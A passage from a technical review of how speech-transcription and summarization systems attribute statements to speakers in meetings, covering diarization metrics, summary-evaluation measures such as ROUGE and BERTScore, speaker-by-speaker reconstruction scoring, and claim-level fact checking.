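| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 58.3%, 78.5% | 39.1%, 74.7% | 91.2%, 98.4% |

In the interviews, VibeVoice's DER was less than half of DiCoW's, but its cpWER was slightly higher. In the office meetings, Gemini 3.0 Flash, a general-purpose model, had a DER of 74.7% but a cpWER close to VibeVoice's. Because cpWER ignores timing, many of Gemini's diarization errors there were probably errors in when someone spoke rather than who spoke. According to Cornell and colleagues, the two metrics can also disagree when a system joins a speaker's short utterances across the pauses between them. This adds false speech, which raises DER, but it gives the speech recognizer more context and often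 makes the transcribed words more accurate.

cpWER is the more useful of the two for measuring misattribution, but it counts misheard words as well as misattributed ones. Comparing it with the ordinary word error rate for the same transcript gives a rough idea of how much of the error comes from misattribution. In the worked example, misattribution accounts for all of the error.

### From "Speaker 2" to Ben

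Software identifies a speaker by comparing the speech with a stored voiceprint, a numerical description of how someone sounds. Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026), in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, tested whether software gives people the same identity from one meeting to the next. One possible error is a false split, where one person is recorded as two, so a search for Ben's objections finds only some of them. The other is a false merge, where two people are recorded as one, so Ben's record includes things Dev said.

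Ordinary cpWER can't detect either error across meetings because it matches speaker labels to people separately for each recording. Vispute and colleagues instead use one matching for the whole collection. If Ben is "Speaker 1" on Monday and "Speaker 3" on Tuesday, the usual score may be perfect on both days, but theirs counts his words from one of those days as errors.

The study applied this measure to 129 office meetings, the same meetings with added noise, and a set of dinner parties. The best system, ThyVoice, had an average error rate of 47%, and the next best had 55%. The researchers work for Foyer, which makes ThyVoice, so the ranking needs an independent test. The rates are high partly because two of the three conditions were deliberately difficult and each misattributed word counts twice.

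### What voice samples and documents add

A meeting assistant at a company may also have a staff list, calendar entries, emails and slides. *OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these help. The researchers, who work for the transcription company Otter.ai, released 2,126 simulated meetings from 160 invented organizations, with 570 hours of synthetic speech. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first created each organization's people, projects and tasks, then wrote the meetings and documents from them. The researchers therefore know who is responsible for each task, which is often unclear in a real meeting.

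In one test, a set of OpenAI models and a set of Google models each processed 238 meetings three times, with more context each time. GPT-5.5 wrote the notes in the OpenAI set. In the Google set, Gemini 3 Flash wrote the notes and Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized the voices.

| Measure | Models | Audio only | Plus their own notes on earlier meetings | Plus voice samples and documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
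| Tasks assigned to the right person | OpenAI | 48.5% | 50.4% | 69.0% |
| Tasks assigned to the right person | Google | 6.9% | 7.1% | 63.0% |
| Same name for a person across meetings | OpenAI | 22.0% | 21.9% | 47.6% |
| Same name for a person across meetings | Google | 26.5% | 25.4% | 34.9% |

The first two rows can't be compared with each other, because OpenAI's models got credit for part of a name while Google's had to produce the exact name. The improvement within each row is more informative. A system that has only the audio must guess names from what people call each other. The OpenAI models wrote Devon Ashby's name as "Bevan" with only the audio, as "Devin" when they had their earlier notes, and correctly only with the full context.

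The models' own notes on earlier meetings barely helped, perhaps because the notes repeated earlier mistakes. The word error rate also changed little, from 16.2% to 14.4% for OpenAI, so the systems mainly got better at identifying people rather than recognizing words.

Porada and colleagues also tested voice samples and documents separately, using the OpenAI models on a smaller set of 50 meetings. With earlier notes, the models assigned 52.4% of tasks correctly. Adding voice samples raised this to 69.8%, adding documents raised it to 75.2%, and adding both raised it to 79.2%. Most of the benefit overlaps, so a company that already supplies a staff list and emails would gain only about four points from recording everyone's voice.

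The value of voice samples could be different with real people. The speech synthesizer used each person's sample as the pattern for everything that person said, so the match was probably closer than it would be for someone who has a cold or sits far from the microphone. Porada and colleagues also checked eight real AMI meetings, but without voice samples. The extra context there was only the meeting's title and the system's own notes on earlier meetings, and it raised the average faithfulness rating from 3.50 to 3.63 out of 5.

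### Asking the participants

The people in the room usually know who said what, but they can't read a running transcript while they talk. A system built by He and colleagues instead shows them a short summary of each speaker's recent contributions. A participant who notices an error can say, "Hey Cobi, it wasn't Sara who mentioned overfitting; it was Rosa." A language model then finds the sentence in the transcript and changes its speaker label. If the passage is long enough, the system also stores it as a new sample of Rosa's voice to help recognize her later.

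On 16 AMI meetings, the full system reduced diarization error rate (DER) from 36.3% to 24.7%. Speaker confusion, one component of DER, fell by about 53%, from 22.1% to 10.4%. The corrections themselves contributed almost nothing to that drop. Splitting segments that contained several voices reduced speaker confusion to 17.3% without participants' help, and adding label corrections left it at 17.7%. Because each correction fixes only one sentence, speaker confusion fell further only when the system learned from the corrected speech, which gave it better voice samples that can prevent many later errors.

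GPT-4o simulated the participants in this test, with access to the true transcript. A manual check of eight other meetings found that 78.9% of its corrections were accurate. The scoring excluded overlapping speech, where transcription systems have the most trouble. In a pilot, three of the researchers held conversations totaling about 51 minutes and made 13 corrections, of which the prototype detected nine. A typical correction took 18.5 seconds, which seems like a lot to ask of people in a meeting.

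Short summaries worked slightly better than showing the last ten segments in full, and were about a quarter as long. But He and colleagues found that even GPT-4o sometimes made subtle mistakes when summarizing a correct transcript, and a participant who trusts a mistaken summary might change a label that was right.

### Do transcription errors reach the summary?

In the CHiME review, the link between fewer transcription errors and better summaries was surprisingly weak. Cornell and colleagues took the competing teams' transcripts of office meetings, each about six minutes long, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash summarize them in about 200 words. They prompted it to make clear who said what, who proposed ideas and who took on tasks. The transcripts labeled people "speaker 1", "speaker 2" and so on, and the researchers renumbered these labels to match the human transcript as closely as possible, so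 that a harmless difference in numbering would not count as an error.

Gemini wrote eight summaries from each transcript, and the researchers scored them in three ways:

- G-Eval prompts GPT-4o to rate a summary's coherence, relevance, fluency and consistency, which here means whether the human transcript supports its facts.
- UniEval uses a smaller model, trained for the purpose, to rate similar qualities with the help of a reference summary.
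- ROUGE counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with reference summaries, which Gemini had written from the human transcripts.

The best team's transcripts had an error rate of about 11% and the worst team's about 70%, using a version of cpWER that also requires each word to appear at roughly the right time. Yet most differences between the teams' G-Eval scores were within one standard error. Across 1,760 combinations of system and recording, the correlation between transcription errors and G-Eval's consistency rating was −0.54, where −1 would mean that the rating always fell in proportion to the errors. The correlation was −0.34 for ROUGE-1, which counts single words, and −0.07 for UniEval's consistency rating. In preliminary tests without the instruction about speakers, the summaries were so general that transcription errors had no appreciable correlation with any score.

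Cornell and colleagues also deliberately damaged the human transcripts. In one version they deleted each word with a probability of 50%, in another they gave every utterance a random speaker label, and in a third they did both. They report an appreciable drop in summary scores only for the two versions with deleted words, although random labels alone produced the highest error rate of the three, 114%.

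The review's explanation is that language models are remarkably good at recovering from transcription errors. This explains missing words, which a model can often guess from the rest of the sentence, much better than it explains random labels. In a five-person meeting, a random label is right about one time in five, and the text gives the model almost no way to recover the original numbering. Unless Gemini ignored the instruction to name speakers, many of its attributions must have been wrong, yet the scores barely reflected those errors.

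G-Eval could in principle have detected misattribution, because GPT-4o had the human transcript with the correct labels. But it gives one consistency rating to the whole summary, so a wrong name is only one of many things that might affect the rating. Swapping two speakers' numbers does not change ROUGE-1, and UniEval's consistency rating hardly responded to transcription errors of any kind. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a summary can keep the main topics of a badly transcribed meeting, but it provides little evidence about whether the summary attributes those topics to the right people.

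### When the transcript is correct

Even with a perfect transcript, the model must resolve references and rewrite the conversation. This is hardest when the speakers share knowledge that they don't mention. In *What Are They Talking About?* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), pairs of doctoral students read a news article and then discussed it, producing 100 discussions full of expressions like "him" and "this team". Annotators divided the discussions into 873 opinions and spelled out the references. One opinion was that Rees-Zammit had been wise to sign with the Kansas City Chiefs.

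Twelve models received the article and the discussion and had to summarize the necessary background and each person's opinions. GPT-4o then checked whether each opinion appeared clearly in the summary and, if not, classified the error. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the rates are out of date, but the types of error are still instructive.

GPT-4o's summaries covered 76% of the opinions when it selected background paragraphs from the article, and 69% when it wrote the background in its own words. In the first setting, it resolved a reference incorrectly in 56% of the opinions it missed and left a reference unclear in another 27%. It credited the opinion to the wrong person in only 3% of the misses, or about 0.7% of all opinions, and no model had a higher share of misses of this kind. Asking the models to reconsider made little difference, and most became more likely to leave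 a reference unclear than to explain it wrongly.

The low rate of misattribution is encouraging, but these discussions had only two speakers. In a larger group, the model can misattribute a view by mistaking whom a speaker is referring to. Suppose Ben objects to a test and Chloe says, "I agree with him about the test." If the model links "him" to Dev, the summary may describe Chloe as supporting Dev's objection, even though Dev never objected and every speaker label in the transcript is correct.

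The models in this benchmark had the article, but in a workplace the explanation of "that idea" may be in an email or last week's meeting. The documents that helped with names in *OSynth* might therefore help here too, though Porada and colleagues did not measure that effect separately.

### Comparing two transcripts of the same meeting

To find out whether a product's errors come mainly from the audio or from the language model, a tester can run the same summarizer, with the same prompt, on a human transcript and an automatic transcript of the same meetings. The tester then checks every statement that the summaries credit to a person against the human transcript. Suppose 4% of these statements have the wrong speaker when the model works from the human transcript, and 11% when it works from the automatic one. The 4% comes from resolving references and rewriting, and the additional seven percentage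 points come from the audio stages.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MISP-Meeting*, did something similar with six Mandarin meetings, giving the same language models transcripts of different quality. As the share of wrong characters fell from 61% to 20%, one ROUGE score improved by 8.6% for brief summaries and 15% for detailed ones. The survey *Summarizing Speech* (2025) also reports clear gaps between summaries of automatic and manual transcripts. But Chen and colleagues supplied the correct speaker turns in every condition, so their experiment could not show the effect of diarization errors. ROUGE would also have been a poor way to find them.

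Two mixed transcripts would make the test more precise. One has the human transcript's words with the automatic speaker labels, and the other has the automatic words with the human labels. If summaries of the first contain many more misattributions than summaries of the fully human transcript, the problem is in diarization or naming. If summaries of the second do, the problem is in speech recognition, for example because the software misheard a name that people used to address each other.

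Summaries vary between runs, so the test needs several per transcript, as in the CHiME experiment. It should also keep the names the product assigned. Renumbering the speakers to get the best match was reasonable for comparing transcription systems, but here it would hide the error if the software consistently called Ben "Dev".

The difference between the two error rates is a net effect. A summarizer can correct some wrong labels, for instance when Ana's reply, "Ben, why do you object?", shows that Ben was the previous speaker. It can also make new mistakes when a garbled sentence no longer shows who "he" is. If the difference is small, the automatic transcript may be accurate, or the summarizer may be making up for the transcript's errors. Checking the automatic transcript's speaker labels against the human transcript will show which.

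## Can a summary score tell who said what?

In the CHiME experiment, giving every utterance a random speaker label barely lowered the summary scores. This is partly because researchers often grade summaries with overlap metrics, which measure how similar a summary's words or meaning are to those of another text, usually a reference summary. Two summaries that differ only in who said what are almost the same text, so they get similar scores.

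### Why swapping two names barely matters

ROUGE, long the standard metric for summaries, counts shared n-grams, or sequences of n consecutive words. ROUGE-1 uses single words and ROUGE-2 uses pairs. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. For n-grams, the calculation is:

precision = shared n-grams / n-grams in the summary

recall = shared n-grams / n-grams in the reference

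F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference summary is "Ana proposed shipping on Friday. Ben objected to shipping before a security test passes." The table gives the F1 scores of two other summaries, ignoring punctuation.

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben proposed shipping on Friday. Ana objected to shipping before a security test passes. | 100% | 77% | 86% |
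| Ana suggested releasing the software on Friday, but Ben wanted a security test to pass first. | 53% | 21% | 47% |

The false summary scores higher than the true one on all three versions. ROUGE-1 ignores word order, so swapping the names doesn't change the score. *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization* (2026) reports that even shuffling the words of summaries left their ROUGE-1 scores unchanged. ROUGE-2 drops because three of the 13 word pairs include a swapped name, but the drop is smaller for longer summaries. QMSum's reference summaries average about 70 words. Swapping two names in the middle of sentences would break four of the 69 word pairs in such a summary and leave ROUGE-2 at 94%.

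Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, addressed ROUGE's trouble with paraphrases. Their metric uses a language model to turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and the words around it. It then pairs every token with the most similar token in the other text. If xᵢ are the vectors of the reference and yⱼ those of the summary:

recall = average over i of maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

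precision = average over j of maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. BERTScore usually means the F1 of these two numbers. "Releasing" can now match "shipping". "Ana" also has a slightly different vector before "proposed" than before "objected", so a swap lowers the score. But the best match for "Ana" is probably still "Ana", wherever the name appears in the other text, and it is only one token in the average.

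Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on pairs of sentences with swapped words, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". Given one true paraphrase and one pair with a different meaning, BERTScore rated the true paraphrase higher about 69% of the time, compared with about 54% for ROUGE-L and 50% for guessing. A version of the language model BERT trained on swapped sentences reached 83%, so software can be trained to detect swaps, but a general measure of similarity is not very good at it. The researchers also acknowledge that BERTScore has difficulty with factual errors, such as a translation that received a high score despite saying "Tuesday" instead of "Monday".

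Tests on summaries give similar results. *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) used GPT-4o to make each sentence of some reference summaries false by changing a few words, and ROUGE-L and BERTScore hardly fell. But both metrics change a lot after edits that should not matter. In *Information Satisfaction* (2026), Cachola, Kriz and colleagues had a language model expand summaries of scientific papers without adding information, and ROUGE and BERTScore fell consistently as the summaries grew longer.

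### A test on meeting summaries

In 2024, Kirstein and colleagues checked whether common metrics respond to the errors people find in meeting summaries. Four graduate students marked errors in five models' summaries of 35 QMSum meetings. The researchers then correlated the metrics' scores with the errors in the 35 summaries by LED, a model now long out of date. A negative correlation means summaries with the error tended to score lower, as they should.

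| Metric | Missing information | Wrong references | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | −0.40 | −0.07 | 0.05 |
| ROUGE-2 | −0.20 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.29 | −0.04 | 0.02 |
| BERTScore | −0.16 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| BLEU | −0.20 | −0.09 | 0.32 |
| QuestEval | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

BLEU is a word-matching metric from machine translation. QuestEval generates questions from one text and has a model answer them using another. "Hallucination" here covers both invented and distorted content.

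ROUGE-1 dropped when a summary left out important information, but none of these metrics changed clearly in response to wrong references. This agrees with the arithmetic above, but it isn't strong evidence that the metrics can't detect wrong references. With 35 summaries, a correlation has to exceed about 0.33 to be statistically significant, and this kind of model rarely made wrong references.

When the annotators rated how serious each error was, more serious hallucinations correlated significantly with higher scores on BLEU (0.35) and QuestEval (0.34). Kirstein and colleagues suggest that QuestEval's questions were not rigorous enough to expose invented details.

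They also report that perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, rewarded wrong references, with a correlation of 0.44. This correlation is hard to interpret because lower perplexity is better. Unless the researchers reversed the scale, a positive correlation would mean that perplexity penalized these errors.

### A debate about doughnuts

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy debate. John wants to spend more money on doughnuts, Paul thinks this is a waste, and Ringo would rather buy pastries. The researchers scored four summaries of the debate, first as a whole and then one speaker at a time.

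| Summary | ROUGE-2, whole summary | BERTScore, whole summary | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's positions reversed | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Legitimate paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

By the usual method, the paraphrase gets the lowest score even though it is accurate. The last column comes from a method that Cunningham and colleagues designed to make attribution count:

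1. A second language model, the reconstructor, receives the summary and the name of one speaker. It never sees the debate.
2. It writes down what the summary says about that speaker's issues, positions, arguments and proposals.
3. BERTScore compares this reconstruction with the speaker's original speech.
4. After repeating this for every speech, the researchers average the scores.

If a summary attributes John's support for doughnuts to Paul, the reconstruction of Paul's speech will be a poor match for what he said. John's words elsewhere in the summary can no longer make up for the mistake. If a summary omits Ringo, his reconstruction is empty and scores 0.

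The method scores the paraphrase above both faulty summaries, but only 0.06 above the reversal. The paraphrase scores 0.21 below the faithful summary. A real summary that scored 0.53 could be a loose but accurate paraphrase, or it could swap two people's positions. The method still uses BERTScore to compare text, so BERTScore's weaknesses remain within each speaker's score. This is one reason to compare arguments instead of wording, as *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) proposes.

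The average also doesn't show which error occurred, so the individual scores are more useful. The summary without Ringo scores 0.51, as expected if he gets 0 and the other two keep their 0.77. The reversal has nearly the same average, but if Ringo's score is unaffected, John and Paul must average just under 0.4.

BERTScore's recall and precision help to separate omission from misrepresentation. Recall is low when much of a speech is missing from what the summary attributes to the speaker, and precision is low when the summary attributes things to the speaker that the speech doesn't support.

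### Can the second model be trusted?

The method would fail if the reconstructor missed statements or invented them. Cunningham and colleagues used Qwen3-30B, an open model that wrote none of the summaries, as the reconstructor and checked it in two ways. First, they had four models reconstruct 147 speeches from seven summaries. The correlations between the models' scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.86, so the choice of reconstructor made only a moderate difference.

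Then three experts judged whether Qwen3's reconstructions for 30 speakers were accurate and complete. The reconstructions passed 96% of the time, and pairs of experts agreed on 93% of their judgments.

This is good evidence that Qwen3 can find what a summary says about a speaker. It doesn't show that a low score means the summary misreported that speaker, because nobody compared the scores with human judgments of the summaries themselves.

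### Speakers in the middle of a debate

The main experiment used the 50 European Parliament debates, in which 708 people spoke. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and two smaller open models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, each summarized every debate with four methods. They applied each method once to the official English translation and once to the multilingual transcript, producing 2,000 summaries.

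To measure the effect of speaking order, the researchers fitted a curve to the scores for each model:

ln(μ / (1 − μ)) = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x²

μ is the expected score of a speech, and x is its place in the debate, from about 0 for the first speech to 1 for the last. The logarithm keeps μ between 0 and 1. For Claude Sonnet 4's ordinary summaries, the coefficients are −0.174, −4.410 and 3.311. For a speech halfway through the debate, the formula gives −0.174 − 2.205 + 0.828 = −1.551, which corresponds to an expected score of 0.17.

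The table gives the scores that the published coefficients imply for a speech at the start, in the middle and at the end of a debate. These scores measure similarity, so a score of 0.17 doesn't mean the summary included 17% of the speech.

| Model | Ordinary summary | Hierarchical, one level | Hierarchical, two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.47, 0.49, 0.45 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.41 |
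| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46, 0.17, 0.22 | 0.44, 0.20, 0.21 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35, 0.18, 0.20 | 0.34, 0.20, 0.19 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14, 0.08, 0.19 | 0.17, 0.08, 0.55 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09, 0.06, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.07, 0.28 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.09 |

In ordinary summaries, the Claude models represented early speakers much better than later ones, while Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favored the end of the debate. GPT-5 came closest to representing all speakers equally. For the two small models, many speakers in the middle scored about 0 because the summary omitted them. A reader without a list of the speakers would not notice the omission.

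The simplest remedy is to ask for fairness, and one of the four methods did this by telling the model to "give equal attention to all speakers". This had no significant effect on any model's speaking-order bias, and it significantly lowered GPT-5's scores overall. By the same calculation, its score for a speech in the middle of a debate fell from 0.42 to 0.28. The study doesn't explain this drop, but it is a reason to check whether such an instruction helps.

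### Summarizing each speech first

Hierarchical summarization means summarizing the parts of a text first and then summarizing those summaries. Cunningham and colleagues tried two versions. In the one-level version, the model makes notes on each speech, recording a headline, the issue, the speaker's position, arguments and proposals, and two or three quotations. It then combines these notes into a summary of the debate. In the two-level version, the model first turns the notes from all the speeches into four summaries, one each for the issues, positions, arguments and proposals, and then combines those.

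Cunningham and colleagues conclude that hierarchical summarization reduces the bias in all five models. With the two-level version, the differences between the coefficients for early, middle and late speakers do shrink for every model except GPT-5, which had little bias to begin with. But there was no such reduction with the one-level version in the smaller models. With Phi-4, the coefficient for the last speakers rose from 0.19 to 0.55 while the one for middle speakers stayed at 0.08, so the bias became much worse.

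Even the two-level version achieved part of its fairness by representing early speakers less well. With Claude Sonnet 4, the score for a speech in the middle rose from 0.17 to 0.26, but the score for one at the start fell from 0.46 to 0.38. The choice of model made a larger difference. GPT-5's ordinary summaries represented the middle of a debate better than any other model did with either hierarchical method.

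Summarizing in stages also creates more opportunities for error, since a mistake in the notes on a speech can pass into anything the model builds from them. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, warn that repeated merging can amplify hallucinations. They got better results on legal and narrative texts when they added source passages back during merging. Cunningham and colleagues analyzed speaking order using only the F1 score, in which better coverage could hide an increase in distortion.

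It is also unclear whether the method would work for ordinary meetings. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier research in which hierarchical summarization improved summaries of scientific papers but worsened summaries of other kinds of text. They believe it worked on their debates because they divided the material by issue, position, argument and proposal, rather than at arbitrary points.

Parliamentary speeches suit this method because most of them make sense on their own. In an AMI meeting, a turn may be just "yeah" or "let's go with that", which doesn't show what the speaker accepted without the earlier turns. A meeting would probably have to be split by topic instead, so each part would contain several speakers and the model would again have to track who said what.

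### Language and party

Members of the European Parliament speak in many languages, and the summaries were all in English. Cunningham and colleagues grouped the languages by their number of Wikipedia articles, a rough measure of how much text in each language the models were trained on. Speeches in languages with fewer articles scored lower across the models, though speaking order had a larger effect. In Phi-4 and Gemma 3, speeches from the middle of a debate scored so poorly that the researchers could detect no difference between languages there. Hierarchical summarization barely improved the Claude models' results.

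The penalty appeared even when the models worked from the official English translations. The researchers suggest that these translations had already lost information, since the Parliament often translates through a third language. The metric itself may also be biased. In both conditions, the researchers compared the English reconstruction with the speech in its original language, using vectors from a multilingual model. If that model handles Estonian less well than German, an equally good summary of an Estonian speech will score lower. The researchers acknowledge this weakness and note that they had few speeches in the smaller languages. Scoring careful human summaries of speeches in each language would show how much of the gap comes from the metric.

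After accounting for speaking order, Cunningham and colleagues found that the Claude models represented left-of-center groups better than others. Phi-4 did too, but this was visible only with hierarchical summarization, because its ordinary summaries left out so many people from every party. The favored groups had higher recall, meaning that more of what they said appeared in the summary under their names. The bias was therefore mainly one of omission, and the study did not find that the models attributed more false statements to right-of-center politicians.

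The analysis doesn't account for the length of the speeches, and a summary can cover a short speech more fully than a long one. If left-of-center speakers gave shorter speeches, they would have higher recall even if the model had no political preference. The researchers also gave a precision of 1 to every speaker left out of a summary, because it attributed nothing false to them. This is reasonable, but a party can then look accurately represented because the summaries rarely mention it. Precision would be more informative if it covered only the speakers who appear in the summary.

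### Comparing thousands of calls with their summaries

BlindSpot, a system from the contact-center software company Observe.AI, checks summaries for bias without reconstructing anyone's contribution. In *Spot the BlindSpots*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2025) used it to compare 2,500 real customer-service calls with summaries by 20 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.

BlindSpot splits each summary into short claims, then labels both the claims and the turns of the call in 15 ways, such as by speaker, topic, sentiment and position in the call. GPT-4o assigns the labels that require interpretation, and a human annotator agreed with 93.7% of its labels in a sample. For each kind of label, BlindSpot then calculates how much the make-up of the summary differs from that of the call:

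fidelity gap = ½ Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|

P(c) is the share of turns with label c, and Q(c) is the share of claims with that label. If the agent speaks half the turns but accounts for 65% of the claims, the fidelity gap for speaker is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15. A second measure, coverage, is the percentage of the call's labels that also appear in the summary.

Averaging over thousands of calls can reveal a pattern that no single summary would show. Compared with the calls, summaries from all 20 models gave more space to negative sentiment and the early part of the call, and less to friendly conversation and agents' instructions. These differences are not necessarily errors. A summary that devoted a tenth of its length to greetings because a tenth of the turns were greetings would match the call more closely but be less useful.

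Mayilvaghanan and colleagues then wrote a prompt that warned against the specific biases they had found, and tried it on nine of the models. Average coverage rose by 3.6 percentage points and the average fidelity gap fell by 0.026. Targeted instructions may therefore work better than a general request for equal attention, although the two studies measured different things. Most models wrote longer summaries with the new prompt, which probably explains some of the gain. Length can't explain all of it, because GPT-4.1's coverage rose by 2.5 points with almost no change in length.

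The speaker gap can miss misattributed statements because it compares only how much of the call and the summary each speaker accounts for. The only speaker labels are "agent" and "customer". Suppose a customer offers to return a router and the agent offers to waive a fee. If the summary swaps the two offers, each speaker still has one claim, and the gap stays the same. The low average gap of 0.148 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks for the researchers' conclusion that models can reliably attribute statements.

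BlindSpot also links claims to the turns they summarize and copies some of its labels from those turns. If the speaker label is one of them, a wrong name in the summary would not affect the score. Finding the swapped offers would require checking each claim against the transcript.

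## Can each claim in a summary be checked against a long transcript?

Swapping two names hardly changes the score of a whole summary, but the mistake is easy to see when a sentence sits next to the turn it came from. Checking a summary claim by claim takes advantage of this. A claim is a single checkable statement, and the method has four steps:

1. Split the summary into claims. "Chloe asked whether Dev could run the test by Thursday, and Dev said he might have time" contains two.
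2. Find the turns that are relevant to each claim.
3. Decide whether those turns support the claim.
4. Report the share of claims that have support.

The approach comes from *FActScore* (2023), which measures the accuracy of long texts written by language models. For a text y, the score is:

f(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σ 1[C supports a]

Here A is the set of claims in the text, |A| is the number of claims, and C is the source. The sum adds 1 for each claim a in A that C supports. If a transcript supports 36 of a summary's 40 claims, the score is 90%.

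An entailment model can make the decision in step 3. It predicts whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. "Ana: I propose we ship on Friday" implies "Ana proposed shipping on Friday", but neither implies nor contradicts "Ben has doubts about Friday". Many newer checkers ask a general-purpose language model the same question.

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, lists three assumptions behind the score: whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, every claim is equally important, and the information in the source doesn't conflict or overlap. These are reasonable for an encyclopedia, but a meeting can break all three. Readers may disagree about whether Chloe's "could you" is a request. Falsely reporting that the group chose a release date does far more harm than getting the time of the coffee break wrong. Ana and Ben openly disagree,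 so the transcript contains conflicting statements.

### The faulty summaries, claim by claim

The table applies the method to the five faulty summaries of the constructed meeting, assuming the checker makes no mistakes about what the words mean. In the last column, the checker has no speaker labels and accepts a claim if anyone in the meeting said it.

| Error in the summary | Claims | Supported, with labels | Supported, without labels |
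|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker misattribution | 4 | 2 (50%) | 4 (100%) |
| Merged positions | 5 | 3 (60%) | 5 (100%) |
| Invented consensus | 3 | 1 (33%) | 1 (33%) |
| Fabricated commitment | 3 | 2 (67%) | 2 (67%) |
| Omitted objection | 3 | 3 (100%) | 3 (100%) |

The method works best on the fabricated commitment. "I might have time" doesn't imply "Dev will run the test", whoever said it.

Swapped names can be detected only if the transcript's speaker labels are intact. The summary claims that Ana objects to shipping until the test passes, but it was Ben who said, "I object to shipping until a security test passes." Without his name in front of it, that sentence appears to fully support the claim. Labels can be lost by accident, for instance when software splits a long turn in two and only the first half keeps the name.

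A separate attribution score can detect changes that a general faithfulness rating misses. When the Google models tested by Porada and colleagues received voice samples and documents, they became far better at assigning tasks to the right people, but their summaries' faithfulness rating fell slightly in a subset of 50 meetings.

The merged summary splits into five claims because the sentence "Ana and Ben want to ship on Friday once a security test passes" attributes two wishes to each person. The checker then finds that Ben never asked for Friday and Ana never asked for a test. If the software treats that sentence as a single claim, the summary scores one out of two, and the result no longer shows whose view was misreported.

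The invented consensus, "the group agreed to ship on Friday", gets a low score because no single turn supports it, but no single turn refutes it either. Ben's objection comes closest, but he could have dropped it ten minutes later. An entailment model that compares the claim with one turn at a time will label every pair "neither", meaning the turn neither supports nor contradicts the claim. A checker that treats "neither" as unsupported correctly rejects this claim, but it would also reject many real agreements, because a turn like "OK, let's go with that" doesn't name what the group has accepted. Treating "neither" as acceptable would let through both the real agreements and the invented one.

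The summary that omits Ben's objection scores 100% because it contains no false claims. *FActScore* acknowledges that its metric measures precision but not recall, so a model can raise its score by writing less.

A summary can also mislead when every claim in it is true. "Ben objected to shipping until a security test passes. Ana proposed shipping on Friday" contains two supported claims, but the order wrongly suggests that Ana was answering or overruling Ben. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested whether evaluation methods catch this kind of error. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 1,303 summaries, about half of them of television transcripts, with the same events in the wrong order. FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, ranked a true summary above a reordered one 50.45% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The same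 model reached 64.23% when it compared the whole summary with the source. Zheng and colleagues' own method, which also checks the order of events, scored more than eight points higher than the claim-based methods.

### What it costs to check 40 claims

The transcript of a two-hour meeting is roughly 24,000 tokens long. Two hours of the council meetings that Hu and colleagues collected would be about 21,500 tokens, and two hours of the English meetings in *M³FinMeeting* (2025), a collection of financial meetings, would be about 21,000. Faster speech and long speaker labels increase the count.

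Suppose the summary contains 40 claims and the transcript is 24,000 tokens long. A checker that reads the whole transcript for every claim reads 40 × 24,000 = 960,000 tokens. Reading only 1,000 retrieved tokens per claim reduces the total to 40 × 1,000 = 40,000 tokens, about 96% fewer.

*DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, splits each source into chunks of about 1,000 tokens and gives the checker only the most relevant ones. This cut token costs by more than 80%, and accuracy stayed the same or improved because the model had less irrelevant text to confuse it. The chosen setup cost $0.95 per 1,000 claims and judged 77% of ordinary claims correctly.

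The savings come with a weakness that matters more in meetings than in reports. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, describe a common way to score a summary sentence s. Software finds the K source sentences most similar to s, adds w neighboring sentences on each side to make snippets d₁ to d_K, and keeps the best result:

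score(s) = max over k of M(s, d_k)

M is the checker's score for the sentence against one snippet. The summary's score is the average over all its sentences.

Suppose that an hour after her proposal, Ana says, "Forget what I said earlier, we need more time." The summary claims that Ana wants to ship on Friday. The software retrieves turn 1, which matches the claim almost word for word. It probably misses the retraction, which mentions neither shipping nor Friday. Even if it retrieves both turns, the formula keeps the higher score, so the retraction doesn't affect the result.

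*Don't Scroll Back* (2026), a study of summarizing conversations as they unfold, uses a similar rule. Its checking prompt divides the transcript into sections and counts a summary sentence as supported if any section supports it. The prompt also includes an instruction to identify statements that contradict the transcript, so a model might still detect a retraction, but the two instructions conflict in that case.

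This kind of mistake also occurs in real summaries. *Where did you get that?* (2025) matched human-written summaries to source sentences by similarity. In two cases, the matching sentence described a different period, when the facts were different.

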